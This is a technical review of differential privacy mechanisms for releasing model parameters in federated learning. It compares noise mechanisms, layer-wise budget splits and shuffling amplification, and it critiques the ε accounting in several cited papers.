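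The method becomes much less informative as the number of features grows, because it multiplies one probability per feature. For images of 49 pixels, the predicted accuracy of even the best mechanism rose noticeably only above ε = 4 per pixel, or a total of ε = 196 per image.

The same calculation for a released head gives an impractically large ε. Suppose the head's predictions survive any change of up to 0.01 in every weight. For all 650 weights to stay within that limit with probability 0.5 under Laplace noise, each must do so with probability 0.999, which requires ε = 137 per weight, or about 89,000 in total. In practice, errors in different weights partly cancel in a class score, so a much smaller ε would be enough, but the method does not account for this cancellation.

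### Experiments on parameters

Few tests perturb parameters, and those that do don't settle how the three mechanisms rank. In Yuan and colleagues' test of TLDP, for example, the Laplace and Gaussian baselines performed about equally.

In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning*, Varsani (2025) added noise to clients' model updates over 200 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Laplace noise gave the best accuracy, followed by Gaussian noise and then Gaussian noise with an adaptive clipping length.

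This is the reverse of what the variances would lead us to expect for a network with many parameters, probably because of how the sensitivity was set. Varsani assumed a fixed sensitivity for the Laplace and Gaussian methods and did not clip the updates to enforce it. If both methods use the same sensitivity, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 times the sensitivity over ε for Laplace and 4.84 times for the classical Gaussian rule at δ = 10⁻⁵, so Gaussian noise is larger however many parameters there are. But the ℓ1 sensitivity of a large update can be hundreds of times its ℓ2 sensitivity, so the Laplace release would have needed far more noise if its sensitivity had been set correctly.

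The most direct comparison comes from a study of vehicles that jointly learn to choose routes. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (Salehi, Aras and colleagues, 2026) compares Sun and colleagues' one-bit report with Laplace noise and exactly calibrated Gaussian noise on the same parameters, each clipped to within r of the current global model. The study sets ε for each parameter, not for the whole vector.

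Setting ε per parameter rather than for the whole head changes the order. At ε = 1 per parameter and δ = 10⁻⁵, the variances are 4.7r² for the one-bit report, 8r² for Laplace noise and 56r² for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise now has a much higher variance than Laplace noise instead of a much lower one, because a single parameter has the same ℓ1 and ℓ2 sensitivity. For a head of 650 parameters, this budget adds up to ε = 650. If a client calibrated Gaussian noise to the whole head at that total, its variance would be only about 2.5r², the lowest of all. A reader should therefore check whether ε covers one parameter or all of them before concluding which mechanism is better.

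Salehi and colleagues propose improving the one-bit report by pairing clients. The clients in a pair share a secret random number V, and one uses V to draw its bit while the other uses 1 − V. Each report on its own has the same distribution as before, but their errors tend to cancel. When both weights are at the centre of the range, one client always sends plus and the other minus, so the errors cancel exactly. For two weights halfway to the end of the range at ε = 1, the squared error of the pair's average falls by about 62%.

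The improvement is much smaller if the server might discover the pairs, because two linked reports reveal more than two independent ones. Salehi and colleagues limit this leak by mixing shared and independent randomness. At equal vector-level privacy, their method has a calculated error 16.5% lower than that of independent bits when clients' parameters equal the global model's, a case in which full pairing would eliminate the error.

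In their traffic simulations, vehicles sent signed updates over an unreliable radio link. Including the signature, one-bit uploads were 92.4% smaller than full-precision ones, and the average number of updates that arrived and passed verification rose from 19.6 to 26.5 per round. The additional updates alone would reduce the noise variance of an average by about a quarter, an advantage of short messages that a table of variances leaves out. At ε = 1 per parameter, pairing shortened the mean travel time by 14.3% compared with independent bits.

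The scheme was also tested against an attack that tried to identify the road segment where each vehicle had started. After 100 rounds, the attack was right 91% of the time without privacy. At ε = 0.3 per parameter, it was right 22% of the time with independent bits and 30% with paired bits, compared with 10% for random guessing. Some information still leaked at this budget, which looks strict, because the server sees a noisy copy of every parameter in every round. Each vehicle's total budget is therefore far larger than 0.3.

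## Matching the mechanism to the part of the model

The calculations so far treat the released parameters as one block. Real models have parts that differ in size, range and importance, and a sender can treat them differently as long as it randomises or withholds every part trained on private data. Parts that stayed at public values need no noise, because they would be the same whatever the private data were.

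### Why noise on some layers does not protect the others

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a whole network, adds noise to the head at ε = 1 and sends the backbone without noise. A hospital with different scans would have a different backbone and could not have sent this one. The probability ratio in the definition of LDP is therefore infinite, even with the noise on the head, and the (ε, δ) version holds only with δ = 1, which guarantees no privacy.

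The noise on the head also gives little protection in practice, because the clinic can pass labelled public images through the exact backbone and train a new head to replace the noisy one. If the fine-tuning started from public weights, the clinic can also subtract them from the backbone to get its exact update, which some reconstruction attacks use.

Withholding part of the model works only if the recipient can do without that part. If the hospital fine-tunes the whole model but sends only the head, the clinic has to attach that head to the public backbone, which produces different features from the ones the head was fitted to. The hospital should instead freeze the public backbone and train the head on its features.

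The rule also covers choices made with private data. If the sender prunes a network, the positions of the zeros depend on the training data. If it tries ten public backbones on its own scans and sends a head for the best one, its choice of backbone is also a release. The sender can make such choices on public data, or use a private mechanism and count its privacy budget toward the total.

### LaDP-FL noises only the heavy layers

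LaDP-FL, the scheme of Li and colleagues, breaks this rule by design. After local training, each client goes through its layers as follows:

1. It computes the ℓ2 length of the layer's weights. If the length is below a threshold R, it uploads the layer unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it turns the layer's local weights and the global model's weights into two probability distributions and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much they differ. It caps the result at B and calls it P.
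3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation cΔ/(εP), where Δ is the sensitivity and c a constant.

Both decisions depend on private data, since the lengths and divergences are computed from the trained weights. A recipient can tell which layers arrived without noise. In a noised layer of 100,000 weights where noise dominates, the recipient can also estimate the noise level to within about 0.2% and infer the divergence from it. The privacy theorem sets a minimum noise level but doesn't account for what the level itself reveals.

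Li and colleagues justify step 1 by noting that pruning layers with small weights barely harms a network, so an attacker should learn little from those layers. But a layer's length is a poor measure of its information. In a network with ReLU activations, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, the client can divide one layer's weights and biases by ten and multiply the next layer's weights by ten without changing any prediction. The first layer might then fall below the threshold, although it holds the same information.

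The divergence rule was designed to protect against another client who sees the averaged model, and it makes sense only for that attacker. That client can more easily infer a local layer that resembles the global one, so such a layer gets more noise. But if the recipient reads the upload itself, the rule adds the least noise to the layers that moved furthest from the global model, which have probably learned the most from the private data.

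Their server is fully trusted, so adding noise on the client's side is also inefficient. If ten clients in a round each add noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√10. A trusted server could add noise of σ/10 to the average and give the other clients the same guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 image network and ε = 0.5 per round, LaDP-FL's reported accuracy was 90.06%, compared with 70.59% for Gaussian noise on the whole model and 88.39% for the best competing scheme. The headline improvement of 102.99% is an average of relative gains over five competitors. One of the results in that average is a 1,176% gain on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 1.23% to 15.69%. The relative gain is so large because the baseline was close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

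With the stated settings (a learning rate of 0.1, two local epochs and gradients clipped to length 20), Δ is 8, and at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.02 the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 24 in every noised weight. Averaging over ten clients reduces this to about 7.7, which is still far larger than typical network weights. The required noise on all 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 would have a length of about 81,000 in a single upload, but the reported total over 400 rounds is 51,658. So either the clients noised only a small fraction of the weights or they added less noise than the theorem requires, which may explain the accuracy.

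The δ of 0.02 is also large. A client is expected to join 40 of the 400 rounds, and adding up its δ over those rounds gives 0.8.

Li and colleagues tested protection with an attack that tries to reconstruct images of a class that only other clients hold. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions were further from the real images under LaDP-FL (Fréchet inception distance 121) than with noise on the whole model (111) or no protection (53). The attacking client used the global model, so the test provides no evidence about a recipient who sees the exact layers.

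### Paying for a data-driven choice

A sender can use private data to decide where to add noise if it counts that decision against the privacy budget. In *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for class prototypes, the average feature vectors of a client's examples in each class. Clients add less noise to the features that best separate the classes. The list of these features never leaves the client, but it determines the clipping bounds and the noise, so Wang and colleagues treat it as part of the release.

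The client divides ε between choosing features and releasing them, with ε₁ for the choice. To choose k features, it gives each a score between 0 and H, adds Laplace noise of scale 2kHT/ε₁, where T is the number of rounds, and takes the k highest. It then clips the chosen features and the rest as two separate groups and adds Gaussian noise to each. If the client chooses a quarter of the features, those features get about 37% less noise than they would if all features were treated equally, and the others get about 43% more.

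With correct accounting, choosing 128 of 512 features once at ε₁ = 1 requires noise of scale 256H, although no score exceeds H. A feature with the highest possible score then beats one with a score of zero only 50.1% of the time, so the choice is almost random. The noise scale falls to H only at ε₁ = 256. It is better to rank the features or layers on public data, as Ha and colleagues did for the directions that matter to a classifier, because that ranking uses no privacy budget.

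### Membership leakage differs by layer

Public data can also show which layers leak most. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations via Layer-wise MIA-risk-aware DP-SGD*, trained attackers to decide from a single layer's output whether an image was in the training set. The table gives the attackers' accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. DP-SGD, the standard way to train with noisy clipped gradients, used ε = 8, and the last column shows the paper's variant.

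| Convolutional layer | No noise | DP-SGD | Layer-weighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 49.7% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 54.5% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| 15 | 64.8% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| 17 | 66.1% | 64.7% | 61.8% |

Deeper layers leaked more in all four networks tested, but early layers leaked too. Without noise, the attack on the first layer was right 72.5% of the time in a small network trained on MNIST, and 63.3% of the time in a larger one trained on photographs of faces. These attacks use the layers' outputs, not their weights, but anyone who receives the exact weights can compute the outputs.

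The variant estimates each layer's risk by attacking a separate model trained on public data. It then gives the risky layers a smaller share of each clipped gradient, so that the same noise hides them better. The risk estimates use no privacy budget, but the layer shares also depend on the current batch's private gradients before noise is added. One unusual image can therefore change the shares, and so the contribution of every other image in the batch. The privacy proof bounds only each image's own contribution, so in the worst case the real sensitivity exceeds the stated one by a factor on the order of the batch size.

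Someone who releases finished parameters can use the public risk estimates without this problem by fixing the shares before accessing the private data. Moving noise towards the last layers then reduces the most likely leak without changing the worst-case guarantee for the whole release.

### A range for each layer

The best evidence for treating layers differently comes from an experiment on real weights, in which Sun and colleagues compared one fixed clipping range for the whole network with a separate centre and radius for each layer. Clients reported each weight as one of two values. The table gives accuracy at ε = 10 per weight. This value holds only if the cloud cannot link the weights of one client.

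| Dataset | Clients | One fixed range | A range per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 96.39% | 96.11% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 200 | 86.10% | 87.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 14.28% | 60.37% |

The results at ε = 5 were almost the same, because privacy noise adds little at either budget to the one-bit report's own error of about r. The fixed range for CIFAR-10 had r = 1, which leaves an error of 0.045 in each weight even after averaging over 500 clients, as large as many of the weights themselves. This r was much larger than the 0.075 used for MNIST and the 0.015 used for Fashion-MNIST, but that choice alone does not seem to explain the poor result, since Sun and colleagues also tried other fixed values of r on CIFAR-10 and accuracy stayed around 20%. A range wide enough for the layers with large weights adds too much noise to the layers with small ones, and a narrower range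 cuts off the large weights.

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had only two convolutional layers, which may explain why a single range worked there. For a deeper network, a sender who uses bit-based reports should set a public range for each layer.

With Gaussian noise on a vector clipped by length, the equivalent step is for the sender to divide each layer by a public estimate of its typical size before clipping the whole vector and adding noise. The recipient then multiplies each layer by the same estimate. Without this rescaling, a layer with small weights gets the same noise as one with large weights.

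### What suits each part

The table applies these rules to the usual parts of an image classifier. The counts are for the running example or for a ResNet-18. Except where the last column mentions experiments, the recommendations are based on the variance formulas and have not been tested directly on released parameters.

| Part | Numbers to release | First choice | If the sender must release it | Basis |
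|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 11 million | Freeze at public values | Update, clipped by length, with Gaussian noise | Experiments with noisy gradients |
| Head weights | 640 | Release | Many clients at ε near 1: multi-bit. Larger ε, or one recipient: Gaussian with length clipping | Formulas; experiments with noisy gradients |
| Head biases | 10 | Let the recipient set them | Together with the head, each with its own range | Formulas |
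| Normalisation scales and shifts | 9,600 | Freeze at public values | Change from the public value, with Gaussian noise | Formulas |
| Running statistics | 9,600 | Freeze, or let the recipient recompute them | As for the scales | Definition of LDP |
| Low-rank adapter | 10,000 | Leave out unless clients are very numerous | One of its two factors, with Gaussian noise | Formulas |

A single recipient can use a noisy head only if ε is very large, whichever mechanism the sender picks. If δ must be zero, PrivUnit can replace Gaussian noise for any part of the model clipped by L2 norm.

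### Freezing the backbone

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise added to a vector of d parameters has a norm about 7.46√d times the clipping bound. This factor is about 25,000 for all 11.18 million parameters of a ResNet-18 and 534 for the 5,130 parameters of its head on a ten-class task. Freezing the backbone and releasing only the head therefore reduces the relative noise by a factor of about 47.

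*Mitigating Noise Detriment in Differentially Private Federated Learning with Model Pre-training* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on accuracy. Ten clients trained a shared model for 128 rounds, adding Gaussian noise to their clipped gradients before sending them. Each client had a total privacy budget of ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The networks either started from random weights or were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public image dataset. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

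| Network | All parameters | Head only | Trained from scratch | Full fine-tuning | Head-only tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.55 million | 1,290 | 33.7% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 1.09 million | 1,290 | 27.6% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.18 million | 5,130 | 27.1% | 41.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.29 million | 5,130 | 22.1% | 35.6% | 63.8% |

The advantage of head-only tuning over full fine-tuning grew from 8 points in the two smaller networks to 28 in the largest. This matches the formula, in which noise grows with the number of parameters the clients tune. In Jin and colleagues' results, head-only tuning won in every case but one, although they write that it always won. The exception was the small CNN on Fashion-MNIST, which reached 73.3% with head-only tuning, 74.3% with full fine-tuning and 75.0% when trained from scratch.

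Full fine-tuning outperformed head-only tuning when ε was large enough, because it can adapt the features to the task. It also learned faster for about the first 40 rounds, until its accumulated noise let head-only tuning pass it. A sender with a large privacy budget and few rounds could therefore consider full fine-tuning.

Head-only tuning also leaked slightly more than full fine-tuning to actual attacks at the same ε. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, a membership inference attack had an AUC of 66.1 out of 100 against head-only tuning, 65.0 against full fine-tuning and 57.2 against training from scratch. Guessing gives 50. The model trained from scratch leaked the least, partly because it had learned little, with an accuracy of 24% against 69% for head-only tuning. These results show how much leakage can differ between models with the same formal guarantee.

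These clients released gradients in every round, and the guarantee protected individual records. A client that releases finished weights under client-level protection needs much more noise, which strengthens the case for freezing the backbone.

Some heads are large. The output layer of the smallest GPT-2 model has about 38.6 million weights (50,257 tokens × 768 features), which it shares with the input layer. A sender should freeze such a head, as it would a backbone.

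### Noise in the head and its biases

In a head, noise reaches the class scores in a simple way. If every weight and bias has noise of standard deviation σ and the input has feature vector f, the error in each score has standard deviation

σ · √(‖f‖² + 1).

Features that are large for every input increase this error without helping to separate the classes. Suppose 64 features each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The length of f is then about 8.9, and noise of σ = 0.1 gives an error of 0.90 in each score. If the sender computes each feature's average on public images and subtracts it before training the head, the length falls to 4 and the error to 0.41. The recipient only has to subtract the same averages. The gain assumes the head's weights stay about the same size.

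The sender can leave the biases out of the release. With centred features, each bias mostly reflects how common its class was in training. If a tumour's share of the hospital's scans rises from 1% to 2%, its bias rises by about ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Releasing even one exact bias would therefore reveal the kind of fact that client-level protection is supposed to hide.

The clinic should set the biases from its own class frequencies, because its patients may have a different mix of diseases from the hospital's. If the sender has to release the biases, the multi-bit mechanism can give each one its own range. Ten biases released alone at ε = 8 have slightly less noise under the Laplace mechanism than under the Gaussian one, but releasing them separately uses privacy budget that could have gone to the weights.

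### Normalisation scales and running statistics

Normalisation layers keep the features within a network at a steady size. Nasirigerdeh, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues explain in *Kernel Normalized Convolutional Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of a whole batch of images, while layer and group normalisation use only the current image. All three then multiply the result by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Kernel normalisation works on small patches of one image and has no learned parameters to release.

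A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation has 4,800 channels, each with one scale and one shift. These 9,600 numbers make up less than 0.1% of the network's parameters, but one large error in a scale can reverse the sign of a whole channel. Gaussian noise therefore suits them better than Laplace noise, though freezing the scales avoids the problem.

If fine-tuning has to change the scales, the sender can release the logarithm of the ratio between the new scale and the public one. If fine-tuning moves each scale by at most 20%, this logarithm stays within about ±0.22. Noise of 0.1 in the logarithm changes a typical scale by about 10% and cannot reverse its sign. The shifts can be negative, so the sender should release their difference from the public values instead.

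Batch normalisation also stores a running mean and variance for each channel, which the network uses after training. These add another 9,600 numbers computed directly from the private images. Counts of trainable parameters usually omit them, and turning off gradients does not freeze them, because the software updates them whenever it processes a batch in training mode. In PyTorch, the latest batch makes up 10% of the running mean by default. If a hospital has 1,201 scans and uses batches of 50, the last batch is a single scan, so 10% of every running mean comes from one patient.

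Nasirigerdeh and colleagues point out that batch normalisation does not work with training on noisy gradients, which requires a separate gradient for each image. A client that clips and noises only the finished parameters can still use batch normalisation, provided it randomises the running statistics or resets them to public values before the release. The recipient can also recompute the statistics by passing its own images through the model. If the client keeps the batch-normalisation layers in evaluation mode during fine-tuning, the public statistics never change and need no protection.

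The choice of normalisation also affects accuracy. In tests with noisy gradients at ε = 6, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues found that layer and group normalisation didn't help shallow networks but improved deeper ones, and that kernel normalisation beat both. Those tests trained networks from scratch, but a sender with a good public backbone would usually keep the backbone's existing normalisation.

### Low-rank adapters

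A low-rank adapter modifies a frozen weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a 625 × 625 weight matrix and rank 8, B is 625 × 8 and A is 8 × 625, so the adapter has 10,000 parameters instead of 390,625. Under length clipping, having fewer parameters reduces the noise relative to the signal by a factor of about 6.

But noise in the two factors multiplies. If the sender adds noise N_B and N_A, the recipient computes

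(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + N_B·A + B·N_A + N_B·N_A.

The result is unbiased when the two noises are independent, but the last term grows with the square of the noise level. At σ = 0.1 in both factors, it adds an error of about 0.03 to each entry, and at σ = 1 it adds about 2.8.

Averaging the factors separately causes a different problem. Suppose one client holds B and A and another holds −B and −A. Their adapters are identical, because the signs cancel in the product, but their factors average to zero, so the adapter built from those averages is zero. Clients that start from the same factors will rarely end up with opposite signs, but the product of the averages still differs from the average of the products.

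Both problems disappear if the clients fix A at public random values and train only B. The noise then enters only through N_B·A, and averaging B is the same as averaging the adapters. The release also shrinks from 10,000 numbers to 5,000. The adapter becomes less flexible, but a sender can measure the effect on public data.

Another option is to withhold the adapter. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the backbone stays frozen, each client keeps its own adapter, and only noisy class prototypes leave the client. A class prototype is an average over records, so its sensitivity shrinks as the class grows, unlike that of trained weights. But the scheme protects single records, not the whole dataset. It also suits clients who each want their own model, whereas the clinic needs a complete model from the hospital.

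### Splitting one budget between a head and an adapter

Suppose each client releases a 650-parameter head and a 10,000-parameter adapter with a total budget of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The client clips each part by length and adds Gaussian noise. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection*, express such a split as shares p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1. A part with ℓ2 sensitivity Δᵢ gets noise of

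σᵢ = σ* · Δᵢ/√pᵢ,

where σ* is the noise that a vector of sensitivity 1 would need at the full budget, here 0.60. The losses of the two parts then combine to exactly the full budget. Giving each part ε = 4 and half of δ instead would require about 31% more noise than two equal shares.

The next table gives, for each split, the length of the noise after averaging over 10,000 clients, divided by the clipping length. At a value of 1, the noise is as long as the longest vector that clipping allows.

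| Split | Share for head | Share for adapter | Noise in head | Noise in adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, adapter frozen | 100% | none | 0.31 | none |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0.43 | 1.70 |
| In proportion to √d | 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| In proportion to d | 6% | 94% | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Tan and colleagues recommend splitting the budget in proportion to √d, which minimises the sum of the squared noise values. In this example, the sum is 26% lower than with equal shares or shares in proportion to d. Maximising the total signal-to-noise ratio instead would give the whole budget to the smallest part, which is the first row of the table.

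With 10,000 clients, that row is probably the best choice. Every split that includes the adapter puts more noise than signal in the adapter and adds at least 40% more noise to the head. Fixing one factor of the adapter improves the √d split to 0.59 for the head and 0.99 for the adapter, which is still poor. With a million clients, all the values fall to a tenth of their size, and the adapter becomes practical to include.

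Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that the exact shares matter less than this decision. They trained networks with noisy gradients at ε = 3, both on one machine and in a simulation with 500 clients. Shares proportional to √d matched or beat the other layer-wise splits in nearly every test, usually by less than two points. The comparison with ordinary Gaussian noise on the whole vector is more important. When every layer had the same clipping length, the √d split was more accurate than ordinary noise only on MNIST in centralised training (98.34% against 98.24%). It was less accurate in the other four comparisons, including CIFAR-10 (58.35% against 59.30%).

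The √d split beat ordinary noise in both federated tests, by 0.2 and 1.1 points, when each layer's clipping length followed its median gradient length. But Tan and colleagues computed those medians from the private data without adding noise, and they acknowledge that this rule has no formal privacy guarantee. The gain might persist with medians from public data, but they did not test this.

The √d rule also assumes that the same relative noise does equal harm in the head and the adapter. A sender can check this before using any privacy budget by training the same head and adapter on public data, adding the noise each budget split would leave after averaging, and measuring the accuracy. The test should include the head alone, because the adapter is worth releasing only if it improves the model by more than its noise harms it.

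## Checking that the stated privacy guarantee holds

A released model usually comes with a single value of ε, which a reader can't judge without knowing what part of the release or training it covers. Salehi and colleagues state ε for one parameter, Li and colleagues for one round of training, and Jin and colleagues for a whole training run, so the smallest of three such values need not give the strongest guarantee.

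### What one reported ε covers

Sun and colleagues report 96.24% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1, with 100 clients and 10 rounds of training. Their privacy theorem covers a single weight in a single round. They acknowledge that without shuffling, the total privacy loss would be Tdε for T rounds and d weights. The table applies this formula to a network of 20,490 weights, the size that Varun and colleagues used for MNIST.

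| What ε covers | Value |
|---|---|
| One weight in one round | 1 |
| A layer of 650 weights in one round | 650 |
| All 20,490 weights in one round | 20,490 |
| All 20,490 weights over 10 rounds | 204,900 |

Advanced composition, which accepts a small δ, lowers the last figure only to about 97,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Sun and colleagues' ε applies to each weight, while Bhowmick and colleagues' covers the direction of the whole update. One round of Sun and colleagues' scheme therefore has a larger total ε for any network with more than about 510 weights. Sun and colleagues nevertheless compare their budgets of 1 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10 with Bhowmick and colleagues' 500 and 5,000, and conclude that the larger budgets are not practical.

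If a paper does not state the unit of protection, the reader can often infer it from the noise formula. If clients clip each parameter to radius r, Laplace noise of scale 2r/ε protects one parameter, while protecting all d parameters requires a scale of 2rd/ε. For one-bit reports, the reader should check whether the probability of each bit is computed from the full ε or from ε divided by the number of bits the client sends.

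The network's accuracy also suggests that ε = 1 applies to each weight separately. If it covered all 20,490 weights, the lower bound of Chen, Kairouz and Özgür would put the error in each weight, averaged over 100 clients, at around 14r, and no network would work with errors that large. The error in Sun and colleagues' scheme is only about 0.22r because the scheme uses the full budget for each weight.

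### Splitting and shuffling the weights

Sun and colleagues argue that the total stops growing if the cloud cannot tell which weights came from the same client. After randomising its weights, each client therefore does the following:

1. It splits the model into single weights and labels each one with its position in the network.
2. It picks a random delay for each weight, up to a limit that all clients agree on. Fast clients also wait for the slowest one, so that their speed doesn't identify them.
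3. It sends each weight separately through an anonymous channel, such as a VPN or the Tor network.

The claim is that ε-LDP for each weight is enough because the cloud cannot combine two weights from one client. The same argument is supposed to cover the separate rounds.

With 100 clients each sending 20,490 weights as separate messages, the cloud receives about two million messages a round. For the 2.17-million-weight network that Varun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it would receive 217 million. No two messages from one client may share an address or connection that other clients don't use. If a client sends everything through a VPN address that no other client uses, the cloud can group that client's weights by address.

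The other clients also have to be honest. If the cloud runs 99 of the 100 clients, it can identify their reports and attribute the rest to the remaining client.

The range can also identify a client, although Sun and colleagues say that LDP still holds when each client picks its own range for each weight. Every one-bit report lies exactly κr from the centre, so if a client has an unusual r for a layer, all its reports for that layer lie at the same unusual distance. The cloud can then link those reports, however well the network hides the sender.

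In the formal shuffle model, a separate party called the shuffler mixes the clients' reports, which are typically encrypted so that only the server can read them. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), a review of the field, explains that each client then has a local guarantee against the shuffler and a central guarantee against the server. Sun and colleagues have no shuffler and rely on the delays and the anonymous channels instead.

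Even with perfect anonymity, the total privacy loss across all positions in the network is large. For each position, the cloud still sees how many of the 100 clients reported the higher of the two values. At ε = 1, moving one client's weight from the bottom of its range to the top raises the expected count by 0.46. If the other clients' weights are near the centre, their randomness gives the count a standard deviation of about 5. The shift is then 0.092 standard deviations, so a single count reveals almost nothing about that client.

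But the client affects 20,490 counts in each of 10 rounds, or 204,900 in total. Independent shifts add up as the square root of their number, so the combined shift is 0.092 × √204,900, or about 42 standard deviations. An attacker who knew the other clients' weights could tell two candidate models apart with near certainty. The corresponding central guarantee is about ε = 1,050 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This is far below 204,900, so anonymity helps, but it is far above the reported 1. Bringing the total down to 1 would take about 2.4 million clients in every round.

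### What shuffling provably gives

The proven results concern clients who each send one message. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, showed that shuffling n reports, each with a local budget of ε₀, gives a central guarantee of the order of

(1 − e^(−ε₀)) · √(e^(ε₀) · ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof treats some of the other clients' reports as "clones", which look as if they came from the client under attack. With one-bit reports at ε₀ = 1, each client in effect ignores its weight and tosses a fair coin 54% of the time, so with 10,000 clients the target hides among roughly 5,400 coin tosses. At ε₀ = 5, only 1.3% of the reports act as coin tosses, so few reports hide the target.

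Earlier bounds were looser at large ε₀. *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) proved a bound that holds for any pure LDP procedure but grows as e^(ε₀) instead of e^(ε₀/2). Varun and colleagues quote another bound, 12ε√(ln(1/δ)/n), for their own scheme. Their experiments use 100 clients and ε = 5, so with δ = 10⁻⁵ the bound is about 20, which is worse than the local guarantee of 5.

The sharpest closed formula comes from Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*:

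ε ≤ ln( 1 + (e^(ε₀) − 1) · ( 4√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^(ε₀) + 1)n) + 4/n ) ).

An erratum restricts the formula to certain procedures, because the proof fails when some outputs are too unlikely. The one-bit report meets this restriction, since each of its two outputs always has a probability of at least 1/(e^(ε₀) + 1). The formula also requires n to be at least 8 ln(2/δ) · (e^(ε₀) + 1). The table shows the results for one weight at ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

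| Clients | Central ε after shuffling, for one weight in one round |
|---|---|
| 100 | Formula does not apply (needs at least 364) |
| 1,000 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 |

At the scale of Sun and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the formula gives no improvement even for a single weight, let alone a whole model. If each client sent the 650-parameter head as one message with ε = 1 per weight, ε₀ would be 650, and the formula would require about 10²⁸⁴ clients.

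For clients that send many messages, *Multi-Message Shuffled Privacy in Federated Learning* gives a rule in which the local budget per message has to shrink as the messages multiply. For s messages and a central guarantee of (ε, δ), with ε at most 1, that budget is about

ε · √( n / (4s · ln(1/δ)) ).

With 100 clients, 20,490 weights and a target of ε = 1 for a single round, each weight has a privacy budget of about ε = 0.01 instead of 1. The one-bit report then has a typical error of about 194r, or 19r after averaging over the clients, so the network would fail.

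A client can benefit from shuffling by sending little. In the sampled multi-bit mechanism with m = 1, the client releases only one position and one bit, and ε₀ = 1 covers both. Feldman and colleagues' older bound, which holds for any pure procedure, then applies directly with slightly larger constants. In *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning* (2020), clients similarly compress and randomise each gradient as a unit during training. The paper's privacy lemma limits ε₀ to half of ln(k/ln(1/δ)), where k is the expected number of reports in a round. For 10,000 reports and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 3.4 for the entire gradient.

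Another reason to make ε₀ cover the whole message is that the shuffler may fail. If it colludes with the server, a client using the sampled mechanism still has its local ε of 1, while a client that relied on splitting has a local ε of 20,490 for each round.

### Locating a weight that many clients share

Varun and colleagues' attack, which locates a weight that is nearly the same at every client, needs no link between messages. From the share p of one-bit reports that have the higher value, the server calculates

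c + κr(2p − 1).

To judge how far to trust the result, the recorded rounds are split into two random halves and an estimate is made from each. The closer the two estimates are, the higher the confidence in the result.

After 50 simulated rounds, the error fell from 0.46% of the width of the range at ε = 1 to 0.28% at ε = 5, and it hardly changed between ε = 5 and ε = 10. Varun and colleagues attribute this to the report being unbiased and having only two possible values.

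Any mechanism that lets an aggregator average the clients' weights accurately also lets it find a weight that they share, whether or not the reports are limited to two values. The formula above is the average of the reports, which the aggregator computes anyway. Its error after nT reports is about κr/√(nT), and an average error of 0.46% corresponds to about 700 clients over 50 rounds, within the range of 100 to 2,000 clients that Varun and colleagues simulated. Laplace reports can take infinitely many values, and their average converges on the same weight. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism needs 1.7 times as many reports as the one-bit mechanism, while the best unbiased mechanism of Baek and colleagues needs about 15% fewer than the one-bit mechanism.

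A single client's weight is much better hidden. If the server could link one client's reports over 50 rounds and the weight never changed, the typical error would be 0.31r, or 15% of the width of the range. By then the total ε for that weight would be 50. Locating it to within 0.46% would take about 35,000 reports.

### Staircase randomised response

Varun and colleagues' remedy replaces the two values with many. Their mechanism, staircase randomised response, works as follows:

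1. The clients clip each weight to its range and round it to a fixed number of decimal places. With r = 0.075 and four places, there are 1,501 possible values.
2. For each true value, the mechanism sorts all the possible outputs into groups by their distance from it.
3. Every output in the nearest group has the highest probability. The probability falls in equal steps from one group to the next, and the farthest group's is lower than the nearest group's by a factor of e^ε.

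The group sizes are the same for every true value, so no output can be more than e^ε times as likely for one true value as for another. This proves pure ε-LDP for one weight in one round.

All the outputs lie inside the clipping range, so the report is biased towards the centre. The server can correct for this bias because it knows the groups and their probabilities. It can calculate the average report for each possible weight, then find the weight that matches the average of the reports it receives. Varun and colleagues count the bias as a defence, since its size depends on the unknown weight, and argue that a server could not estimate the frequencies of so many different outputs, but this method doesn't need those frequencies.

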